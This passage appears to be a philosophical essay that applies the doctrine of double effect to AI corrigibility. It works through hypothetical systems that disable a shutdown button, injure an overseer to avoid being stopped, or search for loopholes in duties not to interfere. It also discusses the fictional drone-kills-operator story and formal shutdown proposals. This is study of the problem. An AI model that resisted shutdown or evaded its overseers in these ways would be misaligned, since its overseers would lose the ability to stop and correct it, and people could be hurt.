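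Their next argument is harder to answer. A defender of Quinn might say that the harm must come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent. Sam's absence served Jack, but the drive killed Sam, so Jack's agency would be indirect. But the same reading would excuse the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead. The test would need a link between involvement and harm that is tight enough to make Jack's agency indirect but loose enough to keep the terror bomber's direct. Deciding how tight to make it is the closeness problem again, within the third part of Quinn's definition.

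In some of their other cases, whether agency counts as direct depends on luck. Bill drives off to run Sam over, but Sam notices Bill's flashy car, swerves and dies in a different accident. Since what Bill intended for Sam never happened, it cannot have contributed to the harm, so Bill's agency counts as indirect. The same goes for a terror bomber who aims at a school and hits a hospital. In another case, some people send Mary to carry a box away from valuable books, knowing that it contains a bomb that will probably kill her, and their agency is direct. If they instead send her to put the books into a steel case, but she forgets and carries off the bomb and dies, their agency is indirect, so her mistake seems to make their conduct easier to justify.

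One could avoid these results by judging the plan before anyone carries it out. Fischer and colleagues reply that people also judge acts afterwards, for example when a surgeon sets out to perform a craniotomy and by good luck saves both mother and fetus. They also point out that Quinn's definition refers to what actually contributed to the harm. They are right about the definition, but one could easily rewrite it in terms of what the agent expects. A system that checks its plans before acting would have to use that version because it has only predictions.

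Two of their cases do not depend on luck. In a variation on Lewis's bomber, the plane's final approach creates an optical illusion that convinces the enemy leaders that the city is destroyed. The approach also commits the plane to dropping its bombs, but the leaders are convinced before the bombs fall. The civilians play no part in the illusion, so the bomber's agency is indirect, yet his bombing seems no easier to justify than the one Lewis described. In the last version of the library story, the agents move the bomb from the books to the table where Mary is working. Her presence is of no use to them, so their agency is also indirect, but moving the bomb there seems as bad as sending her to fetch the box.

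The library case is less persuasive than the illusion. Trading a life for some books is so disproportionate that it is hard to tell whether one way of doing it is slightly worse than another. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, who defended a principle much like Quinn's in 2014, also limited it to cases where the good can't come about unless someone is harmed. Nobody had to die for the books, because the agents could have sent a robot or told Mary to leave. That restriction doesn't obviously help with the illusion, since the civilians are doomed once the approach begins.

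Another objection concerns the soldier who throws himself on a grenade, which is usually defended on the ground that he does not intend to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's reply. If someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm as a means, so we should say the same when the soldier jumps. On Quinn's test, both are direct agency. The distinction between means and side effects does not explain why the jump is admirable, which is presumably because the soldier chose it for himself. Killing in self-defence with overwhelming force raises a similar difficulty, because the defender intends the attacker's involvement.

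### McMahan's repair

McMahan (1994) thought Quinn's proposal the most promising available, but too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. It is too strict about jury service, because summoning a juror deliberately involves her in a trial and thereby restricts her liberty, which makes the summons direct agency. Quinn answered by applying his principle only to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent's intention. An ordinary summons violates no right, so the principle does not condemn it.

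This restriction makes the principle too lenient elsewhere. Suppose a man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. The nephew did nothing wrong if he was thinking only of the windows, but if he sent his uncle out hoping to inherit, he did something that double effect ought to rule out. The request violates no right in either case, so Quinn's restricted principle treats the two cases alike.

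McMahan's own version keeps the idea of involvement but replaces the question about rights with a question about what the agent believes. An act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent means to affect or involve a person in her plans and intends an effect on that person which meets one of three conditions:

- The effect is itself bad for the person.
- The agent believes that the same effect is bad for the person under another description.
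- The agent believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause significant harm or a high probability of it.

The third condition covers the craniotomy because the surgeon intends to narrow the fetus's head and knows that this will kill it, whether or not the narrowing and the death are one event. It also covers failed attempts, because it depends on what the agent expects rather than on what happens. The second nephew meets the first condition, since McMahan counts exposure to a risk of death as bad in itself and the nephew intends that exposure.

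To deal with the juror, McMahan adds what he calls nullifiers, facts that cancel the usual significance of intention. The juror has a duty to serve, so there is no special objection to intending that she serve. Consent is another nullifier, which would cover the soldier on the grenade, and so is an attacker's guilt. The woman with the flame-thrower can therefore defend herself even though she engages in direct agency, and she no longer needs to say that the killing was unintended.

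The repair handles most of the cases about luck, and a world model could in principle supply the predictions it requires. The repair's main drawback is the list of nullifiers, which McMahan does not claim to have completed. The optical illusion also remains a problem, because the bomber intends no effect on the civilians. The principle protects people from harm that follows from something the agent intends for them, so it offers no special protection to people whom the plan harms but does not need to involve.

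### Whether intention matters at all

These repairs all assume that an agent's intention can make an act wrong. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, found a difficulty with that assumption in Quinn's explanation. If harming someone as a means is wrong because of the agent's objectionable reasons, then any act done for those reasons should be wrong. But people can act for the same reasons in ways that seem permissible and that double effect is supposed to permit.

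Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon drew the more radical conclusion that, special circumstances aside, intention does not affect whether an act is permissible. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) sets out their arguments using two bomber pilots who do exactly the same thing. Each bombs a military facility and destroys both it and the children's hospital next to it. One wants to destroy the facility, and the other chose it because the explosion would be large enough to kill the children and terrorize the enemy. Suppose one of them asks beforehand whether he may drop the bombs. Thomson thought it would be absurd to tell him to look inside himself for his intention. The reasons for and against the bombing are facts about the war, the facility and the children, which are the same for both pilots.

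Thomson also described Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Surely he may give it to her, even though he would be doing so to kill her. Scanlon's example is a woman who saves a man she hates because his death would enrich her political rival. Scanlon rejected the suggestion that she ought to save him for a better reason. He argued that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason, so permissibility must depend on the act alone.

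McMahan answers these arguments separately. Someone who asks whether she may do something has often not yet formed an intention, so looking inward would settle nothing. But a pilot who already plans to kill the children for effect can sensibly ask whether he may act for that reason, and the answer is no. Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not in order to kill her. McMahan admits that Alfred's false belief complicates this answer, since he cannot knowingly give her a cure while he thinks it is poison. "Permissible" has several senses, depending on whether one goes by the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs, so the question about Alfred has no single answer.

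The case of the woman who saves the man she hates is easier, because double effect forbids only wrongful intentions. Keeping money from a political rival is not an admirable reason for saving a life, but it isn't wrongful. Against Scanlon's claim about choice, McMahan imagines a man who could save a stranger with almost no effort or risk but sees no reason to, because he cares nothing for her. If people could be required to do only what they can choose to do, and this man cannot choose to see her need as a reason, then it would be permissible for him to let her die. McMahan concludes that Scanlon's connection between choice and permissibility must be wrong.

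Frances Kamm, another critic of double effect, argued that if the first pilot may drop the bombs, the people below cannot object when the second pilot drops the same bombs, since they have no right that he act for a good reason. McMahan replies with a case in which a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. The only person who could prevent it would break several bones from the recoil of his gun, so he may stand aside. But he is an altruist who wants the victim's organs for several dying patients, and he fears the murderer will damage them, so he shoots the victim in the head himself. The victim would have died at the same moment anyway, so he is no worse off and, by Kamm's reasoning, seems to have no complaint. Yet killing him seems wrong. Critics such as Kamm and Thomson would want to explain this by the difference between killing and letting die, but that difference, like a difference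 in intention, is a fact about the agent that makes the victim no worse off.

This is a good reply to Kamm's argument, but it doesn't establish that intention matters. A critic could accept that facts about agents sometimes count and still deny that intentions do. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, tries to remove the source of the disagreement. He argues that Thomson and others misunderstand how double effect uses intention when they complain that it makes permissibility depend on a particular agent's character. His formulation relies on the distinction between types of act and particular acts.

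If Thomson and Scanlon are right, whether the surgeon may operate doesn't depend on what he intends, so the closeness problem is no obstacle to deciding. But anyone who still wants to condemn terror bombing and allow some attacks on factories needs another way to distinguish them. A natural replacement is a rule based on whether the harm causes the good. To apply it to the craniotomy, we would have to determine whether the fetus's death helps cause the mother's rescue or whether only the crushing of its skull does. That is as difficult as determining which of the two the surgeon intends.

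An agent's intentions would also still matter when judging the agent or deciding whether to rely on him. In McMahan's example, a commander with a justified mission has two pilots, and the only competent one wants to bomb the hospital for the terror it will cause. McMahan thinks the commander may send him, although the pilot will act wrongly. That seems acceptable if the facility and the hospital can only be destroyed together. But if the hospital survived, this pilot would have a reason to turn round and bomb it again, and a commander who knew only that the first raid was permissible would not have foreseen this.

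## The disabled shutdown button

Even the goal of delivering parcels can give a system an incentive to prevent its shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued that this incentive arises for almost any goal a system might be built to maximize. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' corrections despite such incentives. They used the shutdown button as a small model of the wider problem and did not expect anyone to fit literal buttons to real systems.

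In their model, the system acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the system acts again. It earns its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a delivery system expects 10 points from an uninterrupted day and estimates a 30 per cent chance that somebody will press the button. Interfering with the button would reduce the uninterrupted day's score to 9 points but cut the chance of a press to 5 per cent. If shutting down earns nothing, leaving the button alone is worth 7 points on average and interfering is worth 8.55, so the system interferes.

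The designers could raise the reward for shutting down. Once it passes 6.2 points, the system no longer gains by disabling the button. But if they raise it to 20, the system would give up a point to make a press 90 per cent likely, since that is worth 18.9 points and leaving the button alone is worth only 13. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general terms. They warned that a system with too much to gain from shutdown might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example, though they found that such balancing leaves other parts of the problem unsolved.

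In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved related results for a wider class of systems. One example is a system that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Its working life can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long one. If the system can rank any two prospects, and its rankings are transitive and do not change with the other options on offer, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. It has a preference in the other 30, so it will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Patience makes the problem harder, and a system with none would be of little use. A system that would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101.

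### What "try" adds

Thornley states the shutdown problem as three requirements. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, it should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. An observer could check the first and third requirements without knowing what the system intends. But trying to do something involves aiming at it, so the second requirement already relies on a notion of intention.

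A delivery system with a spotless record makes its overseer less likely to press the shutdown button, but nobody would say it was trying to prevent her. Another system might try to prevent her by sending a false reassurance, and change nothing because she doesn't believe it. Soares and colleagues made a similar point about their own model, in which a manipulative action has some downside for the system and makes a press less likely. They noted that an innocent action can fit this description, as when a system takes extra trouble to ensure that a subsystem it has built will also obey shutdown commands, which reassures the programmers. They also noted that many manipulative actions do not fit it.

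Thornley's formal model includes an action called Prevent, which he describes as trying to prevent the pressing. The mathematics uses only the fact that the system considers a press less likely if it chooses Prevent than if it leaves the button alone. Ignoring whether the system is trying to prevent a press makes little difference in his basic model, because the available actions affect only the chance of a press, so a system that reliably chooses Prevent has nothing else to gain from it.

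Outside the model, actions have more than one effect. Suppose the lorry can take a tunnel that saves ten minutes but also blocks the shutdown signal while the lorry is inside. A system that picks the tunnel may be trying to prevent a shutdown or only to save time, but a successful shutdown becomes less likely either way. Soares and colleagues phrased their requirements in terms of incentives, so that the score must not reward preventing a press of the button. This makes the score the test rather than the system's intention, but the tunnel may score well both because it saves time and because it blocks the signal. One check is whether the system would still choose the tunnel if the signal reached inside. The formal tests discussed later make this kind of check precise.

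### The three cases

In the cut-wire case, the system needs the shutdown signal not to arrive. The overseer suffers no bodily harm, so the only possible harm is that she can no longer stop the system. On the narrow reading, the system need not intend even that, because it needs only to keep running, and it would also have kept running if she had a working button and never used it.

The answer is different under the constitutive criterion. The system chose to make the button useless, and if the button was the overseer's only way of stopping the system, making it useless constitutes making her unable to stop the system. Quinn's test suggests the same answer, because the system intends something for the overseer, namely that her pressing the button should have no effect. If nobody had been able to press the button, the system would have had no reason to touch the wire, so she is the obstacle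 and the agency is eliminative. But Quinn's definition covers only harmful agency, so we can't tell whether it applies until we know whether losing control is a harm.

In the shared-line case, the overseer also dies. The system still needs only to disable the button, and it gains nothing from her death because she could not have stopped it anyway. On the narrow reading, her death is therefore a side effect. The constitutive criterion mostly agrees, because disabling the button does not constitute her death. Each results separately from the loss of power in the line. One could object that the system aims at cutting the line, and that the line includes her medical device much as a bombed district includes its residents. Even then, cutting the line constitutes the device's loss of power, which in turn causes her death. The gap between that loss of power and her death becomes very small if the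 device is a pump that does the work of her heart, because it is hard to distinguish the pump stopping from her circulation stopping.

Quinn's test also treats the death as indirect if the harm must come from the same aspect of her involvement that serves the system. The system needs her to be unable to stop it, but that inability doesn't kill her. If a looser link between involvement and harm were enough, the killing would count as direct, which is the problem Fischer and colleagues found with Jack and Sam. Either way, the plan is disproportionate because her death outweighs the benefit of delivering parcels on time.

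The verdict also depends on the button being the overseer's only means of control. If she could also pull the plug, a disabled button would not protect the deliveries, but her death would. The case would then be a fatal version of the incapacitation case. Even if she could not pull the plug, she might notice the fault if she lived and have the wire mended. Her death would then raise the plan's score a little, so cases in which the death makes no difference to the score may be uncommon.

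In the incapacitation case, the button works and the system needs the overseer not to press it. On the narrow reading, the system intends only to keep her hand from the button, and her injury is a side effect, which is the same excuse the potholers give. On the constitutive criterion, the answer depends on how the act injures her. If she cannot press the button because the system has broken her hands, the injury constitutes the incapacity and the system intends both. If the system locks her in another room and she hurts her shoulder on the door, the confinement causes the injury but does not constitute it, so the injury is a side effect. Many cases fall between these. If the system makes her unconscious, for example, it is unclear whether unconsciousness is only an incapacity or already an injury.

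Quinn's test handles this variety better. Whether the system breaks her hands or locks the door, it deliberately does something to her that serves its purpose, and she is hurt at least partly as a result, so the agency is direct and eliminative. McMahan's revised version would give a less clear verdict on the door, because the verdict depends on whether the system believes that the confinement is bad for her or likely to cause significant harm. A system that expects her to throw herself at the door would meet that condition, but one that expects her to sit and wait might not, unless being locked in is itself bad for her.

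The table lists the verdict on the most serious harm in each case. She also loses the ability to stop the system in the other two cases, even if only temporarily.

| Case | What the system needs | Harm to the overseer | Narrow reading | Constitutive criterion | Quinn's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-wire | A button that does nothing | Loss of the power to stop the system, if that is a harm | Not intended | Intended, if the button was her only way to stop it | Direct and eliminative, if the loss is a harm |
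| Shared-line | A button that does nothing | Death | Not intended | Not intended, though the gap is small if the device replaces an organ | Indirect, unless the link between involvement and harm is loose |
| Incapacitation | An overseer who does not press | Injury | Not intended | Intended if the injury is what incapacitates her | Direct and eliminative |

A system whose goal is to be shut down would belong in a different category. If it frightens the overseer into pressing the button, its plan requires her to be present and afraid, which in Quinn's terms would be opportunistic agency.

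### The operator and the tower

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that turned on its operator, an event that did not take place. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reported no evidence that the simulation had occurred and could not trace the idea's source outside the military.

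The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces the conference organizer's summary of Hamilton's account. In that account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final decision on each strike. Sometimes the operator refused, so the drone killed the operator. In the next round of training, the drone lost points for killing the operator, so it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

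The story provides no evidence about drones. Hamilton maintained that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, but that is an opinion about incentives. The story is useful as a thought experiment because it puts two of the button cases side by side. The attack on the operator is a fatal version of the incapacitation case. The drone needed the operator to be silent but, on the narrow reading, did not need the operator to die. The attack on the tower matches the cut-wire case if the tower was empty and resembles the shared-line case if an engineer was working inside.

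The operator in the story had a veto over individual strikes rather than a shutdown button, but either could keep the drone from earning points. The penalty saved the operator's life but did not protect the veto. A rule against harming people as a means would probably have had the same result if "harm" meant bodily harm. It would have forbidden the attack on the operator but allowed the attack on an empty tower.

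### Losing the power to stop it

An operator whose tower is gone is unhurt but can no longer stop the drone. If that loss is a harm or a wrong, the excuse from the shared-line case does not apply. The overseer's death in that case was a further event, so a system could aim to disable the button without aiming at her death. But disabling the only button constitutes her loss of control, so the system cannot aim at the first and merely foresee the second.

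Fitzpatrick let people deny intending some results that follow only from someone else's rule, as with the lecturer whose grade cost a student her financial aid. An overseer's authority also comes from rules, set by an employer or by law. But a disabled shutdown button leaves her unable to stop the system whatever the rules are, and this inability protects the system's goal. Fitzpatrick's grounds for calling a result unintended therefore do not apply to it.

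The loss is less clearly a harm. Suppose a man takes the batteries from his neighbour's smoke alarm and puts them back a week later. There is no fire that week, and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her, because the alarm was hers and he had no right to disable it. But her week went exactly as it would have otherwise, so he did not harm her if harm means suffering or being worse off than she would have been.

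An overseer can be in the same position. She may never learn that the wire was cut, and she may never have had a reason to press the button. If she was about to press it by mistake and lose a day's deliveries, cutting the wire even left things better. Calling the loss a harm to her personally is also odd if she was only covering someone's shift. The power to press the button belonged to the job, just as a night watchman's alarm does, and a burglar who disables that alarm does not personally injure the watchman.

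One reply is that losing the ability to stop a system exposes people to risk. McMahan counted exposure to a risk of death as bad in itself, so a system that nobody can stop may harm the people around it even if nothing goes wrong. This seems right when the system is dangerous. In Hamilton's story, the operator might have refused a strike because people lived near the missile site, and those people had more to lose than the operator did when the tower was destroyed. But the reply makes the harm depend on what the system might do next. A system that sorts holiday photographs poses almost no risk, and one could still think it had no right to cut the wire to its shutdown button.

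Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot that shows the difference between a person's control and her interests. It manipulates the user and does the opposite of what she tells it, but it works out what she values and shuts down whenever that would be better for her. She gets good results, as measured by her utility, without being in control. Her lack of control matters as soon as her values change. Suppose she comes to want the chatbot simply to obey her. The same policy then gives her an expected utility of minus one, whereas shutting down would have given her zero.

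One might not want a machine to settle this by its own idea of harm, and the literature gives some reason for that caution. D'Alessandro observes that painless disempowerment might or might not count as a moral violation for an AI system, depending on the principles it holds. It would seem more likely to count as one under libertarian duties, which forbid interference and subjugation, than under a principle that compares harms with benefits.

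Disabling the button is probably better described as a wrong to the overseer, or to the people she acts for, that sometimes harms them too. If so, the rule "do not harm people as a means" does not cover the cut-wire case, and a designer has to name the loss of control separately. The wording would need an exception for consent, because a technician who removes an obsolete button at the overseer's request also ends her power to use it but does nothing wrong.

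### Forbidding interference whatever the intention

A designer who is going to name the loss of control anyway could drop intention from the rule and forbid the system to interfere with the button for any reason. Carey and Everitt give the most developed version of this idea. Soares and colleagues had defined corrigibility partly by what a system attempts, and Carey and Everitt replace this with a definition based on behaviour and its consequences. A designer can then test the system's behaviour without looking inside it or assuming that it maximizes anything.

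They call a system's policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the system certainly shuts down.
- **Vigilance.** The policy ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse, in expectation, than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

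Caution is needed because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that stopping it would be a disaster. Together the conditions guarantee that the human does no worse than neutral on average. A vigilant human asks the system to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies. If she doesn't ask, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable overall.

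This settles several questions that intention made difficult. To test obedience, we suppose that the human requests shutdown, even if she never would, and check whether the system shuts down. In the cut-wire case it does not, so it fails, even if the overseer never learned of the cut or never needed the button. The system in the shared-line case fails for the same reason, whether or not the death was a means. The lorry that loses its signal in the tunnel also fails, whatever its reason for going that way. The delivery system with the spotless record passes, because its overseer can still press the button when she should, even though she presses it less often.

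The incapacitation case is harder, because the verdict depends on what counts as a request. If a request means pressing the button, the system is obedient, because it would shut down if the button were pressed, even though the overseer cannot press it. If a request means deciding to stop the system, the system is disobedient, because her decision no longer has any effect. A designer should obviously choose the wider meaning, but this is a choice about how to describe an event, and the narrow description allows the system to pass as obedient, much as a narrow description allowed the potholers' act to pass.

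Under the narrow meaning, only vigilance and caution could rule out the injury, and both depend on weighing benefits. Vigilance requires the overseer to request shutdown only when stopping would be better, so if the deliveries are always worth continuing, an unconscious overseer counts as vigilant. Caution takes her injury into account, but a large enough benefit to her could outweigh it. Carey and Everitt accept such trade-offs. They point out that a shutdown instructable system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since the definition restricts only influence that bears on shutdown.

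The paper also notes that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and that a designer who could write that down could simply tell the system to maximize it, which would remove most of the need for a button. It suggests approximations, such as training the system to explain the consequences of its plans, but says some existing methods will probably fall short because the definition requires vigilance with certainty. Obedience does not depend on anyone's values, but the designer needs a clear idea of what shutdown is. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it may be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network, and useless if the system has passed its work on to others.

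Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes giving the system absolute duties not to interfere with anyone pressing the button and to comply when someone does. The system may still prefer that nobody press it. This is simpler than balancing the rewards so exactly that the system becomes indifferent. Barrington admits that such a system will have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, so the designers must state the duties precisely and train the system properly to follow them.

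Soares and colleagues had already objected to a similar proposal, in which the designers subtract points for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. The penalty gives the system a reason to search for methods that the definition of "blocking" doesn't cover. They thought running such a search was a mistake even if the designers expected the search to fail, and compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. An absolute duty is stronger than a penalty, because no number of parcels can outweigh it, but it doesn't remove the motive to search. Thornley also doubts that training would produce a general enough aversion to interference. He sees no simple formula for what counts as manipulating a button, so a system might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training.

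Risk is a further difficulty for an absolute duty. Any journey could end in a crash that damages the lorry's receiver, so a ban on any chance of interference would keep the lorry in the depot, while a ban only on interference that is certain would let the system take a 90 per cent risk. As D'Alessandro points out, a threshold between these extremes is arbitrary and gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, though some may be far worse than others. Barrington proposes calculating how serious a breach each act would be on average and rounding the result, so that very small risks count as zero. A system could then take one small risk after another until a breach became likely, so he suggests rounding less generously once it has started to take them.

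A rule about the shutdown button also doesn't cover other harms. Suppose the lorry stops whenever the overseer tells it to, but while she is looking elsewhere it forces a cyclist off the road to save ten minutes. It has not interfered with the shutdown signal, so a designer who wanted to treat this harm differently from the noise outside the hospital would still need to say whether forcing the cyclist off the road was a means.

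## An agent that chooses between whole plans

Whether the lorry forced the cyclist off the road as a means depends on what the cyclist's fall did for the lorry's plan. A system that ranks whole plans gives each one a total score, but it may not have a separate reason for each part of the plan. People also choose between whole courses of action, and philosophers disagree about how someone can do this and still intend only part of what she chooses.

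### Deciding on a harm without intending it

Rozeboom states the puzzle as three claims, each of them plausible:

1. Rational Side Effects: a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect of her action without intending it.
2. Holistic Decisions: if she considered the side effect while deliberating and is fully rational, her decision to act is also a decision to bring it about.
3. Decision-to-Intention: people intend whatever they decide to do.

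The three claims cannot all be true. The second and third together imply that Ben, who considered the family's deaths and kept pumping the gas, intended to kill them.

Rozeboom treats the closeness problem as a separate problem. It is serious only if the first claim is true. If that claim is false, a rational person would intend every harm she had considered, and it would hardly matter how close any of them was to her means.

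Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz both rejected Holistic Decisions. Harman thought that a decision should cover only an end and the means to it, because a person can keep track of side effects in her beliefs without the extra effort of deciding on them. Goetz thought that a decision includes only what the agent thinks counts in favour of the action, which leaves out anything she regrets.

Rozeboom replies with the example of a father who cannot both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. He decides to go to the interview, but he finds the choice so uncomfortable that he treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. He has not really settled what to do, because he still has not accepted leaving the child, which is what made him hesitate. Believing that he will do it is not enough, since someone who discovers a serious drawback after making up her mind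 may start deliberating again, even though she now believes that her plan involves it.

This is convincing about people, but it relies on a reluctance that the decision has to overcome, and an optimizer has no such reluctance. It chooses whole plans simply because its search compares only whole plans.

Bratman kept Holistic Decisions and rejected Decision-to-Intention. On his view, a person chooses a whole scenario, but her standing policies can keep parts of it out of her intentions. For example, if Ben has a policy against killing innocent people, intending the deaths would conflict with it. Peet objects that policies have exceptions, as when someone who always wears a seat belt leaves it off in an emergency, so Ben may have made an exception. If he does have the policy and knowingly acts against it, leaving the deaths out of his intentions does not obviously make him consistent. Rozeboom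 adds that, on Bratman's account, a person with no relevant policy has no reason to intend less than the whole scenario.

Bratman's proposal would also work badly as a design for a machine. If a policy against harming people removed harm from the machine's intentions, the machine could still cause the harm without breaking a rule against intended harm.

Rozeboom also rejects Decision-to-Intention, but he looks to the deliberation before a decision to find the limits of the intention. In his example, an employee is considering whether to ask for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. While she deliberates, she has already given the request that purpose. She may notice, and even be pleased, that asking would also distract her supervisor from a colleague's poor work, but that is not her purpose. Rozeboom says that she has a conditional intention to ask in order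 to see the parade if she decides to ask. Once she decides, the intention is no longer conditional. Her decision also covers the side effects, but her intention still does not include them, because if it did, she would have to keep track of the means to each one. Peet finds this hard to accept because it denies that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning.

Peet proposes that people intend one thing rather than another. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping. He does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would gladly keep pumping and spare them if he could. Peet compares this to preference, which always places one thing above an alternative. This lets Peet keep plausible versions of the claims about decision and intention while denying that Ben intends the deaths outright.

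Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, instead accepts that a person intends the whole package she has decided on, but holds that she aims only at the part whose prospect gives her the reason for choosing it. For example, Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a hangover. She opts for both the drunkenness and the risk, but she aims at the drunkenness and merely accepts the risk. Roughley thinks this distinction is real but argues that it cannot support double effect.

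### What an intention does afterwards

Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), identified intentions by the part they play in later thought and action. He gave them three roles:

1. An intention poses further problems about means. Someone who intends to do a thing has to work out how.
2. It rules out conflicting options. She cannot take them while she keeps the intention.
3. It guides her conduct until she reaches the result, so that she adjusts what she does if things go wrong.

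In Bratman's version of the two bombers, reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, the victims are children. The terror bomber attacks their school, while the strategic bomber worries a great deal about their deaths before attacking the munitions plant next to it. Bratman says he is mainly interested in the ordinary psychology behind the distinction, not in double effect itself.

The pilots differ in all three roles. The terror bomber has to find out when the children are in class, but the strategic bomber does not. Suppose that a feint along the coast would help the war effort but would also lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The terror bomber cannot order the feint and keep his plan. The strategic bomber can, and he would be relieved that the school was empty. If the bombs destroy the plant and miss the school, the strategic bomber flies home, while the terror bomber turns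 round to try again.

Roughley calls this a "downstream" account of intention, because it is based on what follows a decision, and he prefers an "upstream" account on which an intention is what a decision produces. He argues that the strategic bomber's conduct in other circumstances proves less than Bratman thought. The pilot would drop his intention to do both if he could destroy the plant without killing the children, but that does not show that he never intended both while he believed them inseparable. This seems right, but Roughley also thinks that the pilot aims only at the destruction of the plant. The target is therefore the same part of the package on both accounts, and Bratman's has the advantage that an observer can apply it without knowing the agent's reasons.

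Artificial intelligence researchers took up the three roles early. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque built a formal model of an agent whose intentions play all three roles and who can foresee side effects without intending them. They did this partly by requiring the agent to keep a goal until, roughly, it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. So a machine can intend some effects and merely foresee others if its designers build in commitments of this kind, but an optimizer that returns the highest-scoring plan need not have any.

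The roles also suit agents who cannot think about everything at once. A person who has made a plan ignores the options it excludes, so she has less to deliberate about. An optimizer with enough computing power could compare every option again at each step, so it would have little reason to rule any out. Bratman later treated the theory of human planners and the design of planning systems with limited resources as different projects, and he conjectured that the two may need different standards for sticking to a plan.

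### Four plans and their totals

Suppose a day of deliveries is worth 10 points and a shutdown is worth nothing. This time the system puts the chance that the overseer will press the button at 20 per cent, so leaving the button alone scores 8. Cutting the wire takes no time and scores 10. The system could also prevent the shutdown by incapacitating the overseer, closing a motorized door on her hand and breaking her hand, but this delays the lorry a little and scores 9.5. The system cuts the wire. If the wire ran through a steel pipe and the system couldn't reach it, the system would break her hand instead.

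The score of 9.5 does not show what the broken hand was for. In a fourth plan, the system sends a surge of power down the line and burns out the button's circuit. Sparks fly from the socket and burn the overseer's neck. The surge also delays the lorry, which lowers the score by half a point, so this plan scores 9.5 too. This is the shared-line case with an injury instead of a death. The broken hand helps the deliveries by keeping the overseer from pressing the button, while the burn does nothing for them. But a ranking that lists each plan with its injuries and its total would show one injury and 9.5 points for both plans.

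The designers might subtract points for injuries. The table compares a fixed penalty with one that depends on the injury's role, and it treats the broken hand as a means.

| Plan | No penalty | 2 points off for any injury | 3 points off for an injury as a means, 1 as a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cut the wire | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Break her hand | 9.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
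| Burn out the circuit | 9.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

The weaker version of double effect, which requires a stronger justification when the harm is a means, needs scoring something like that in the last column. If the wire is out of reach, a system scored this way would burn out the circuit but would not break her hand. It would still disable the button, which a designer may want to forbid separately. No fixed penalty has this result, because a penalty below 1.5 points leaves both harmful plans ahead of doing nothing and one above 1.5 puts both behind. A very large penalty would make the system avoid every foreseen injury of that kind, whether the injury was a means or a side effect.

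A score can encode the difference if the designer defines it over the whole causal history of the day, and not only over how many parcels arrive and how many people get hurt. It could subtract three points if an injury leads to the button staying unpressed and one point for any other injury, which gives the last column of the table. But the score then only applies a distinction that the designer has already made with the words "leads to".

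Those words are also harder to apply than they look. Suppose the burned overseer spends the afternoon in hospital, and nobody mends the circuit while she is away. Her injury has then helped to keep the lorry running. But the system might have chosen the surge even if she had stayed at her desk, because mending the circuit would have taken until evening anyway. A score that counts every helpful injury as a means would need another rule for cases like this, where the help made no difference.

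Peet's account looks well suited to an optimizer, because an optimizer ranks its options. The system ranks breaking the overseer's hand above leaving the button alone, so on this account it intends the first rather than the second. Whether it intends to break her hand rather than leave her unhurt depends on how she would have stayed unhurt. If the door never moved, that alternative scores 8, below the 9.5 for breaking her hand, so the system does intend to injure her rather than leave her unhurt. If the door shut her out of the room without hurting her, the alternative also scores 9.5, and the system has no such intention. This second alternative may not be among the plans the system can carry out. Somebody would have to add it to the comparison, and adding it already assumes that we can separate her injury from her inability to press the button.

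### Where the means could be recorded

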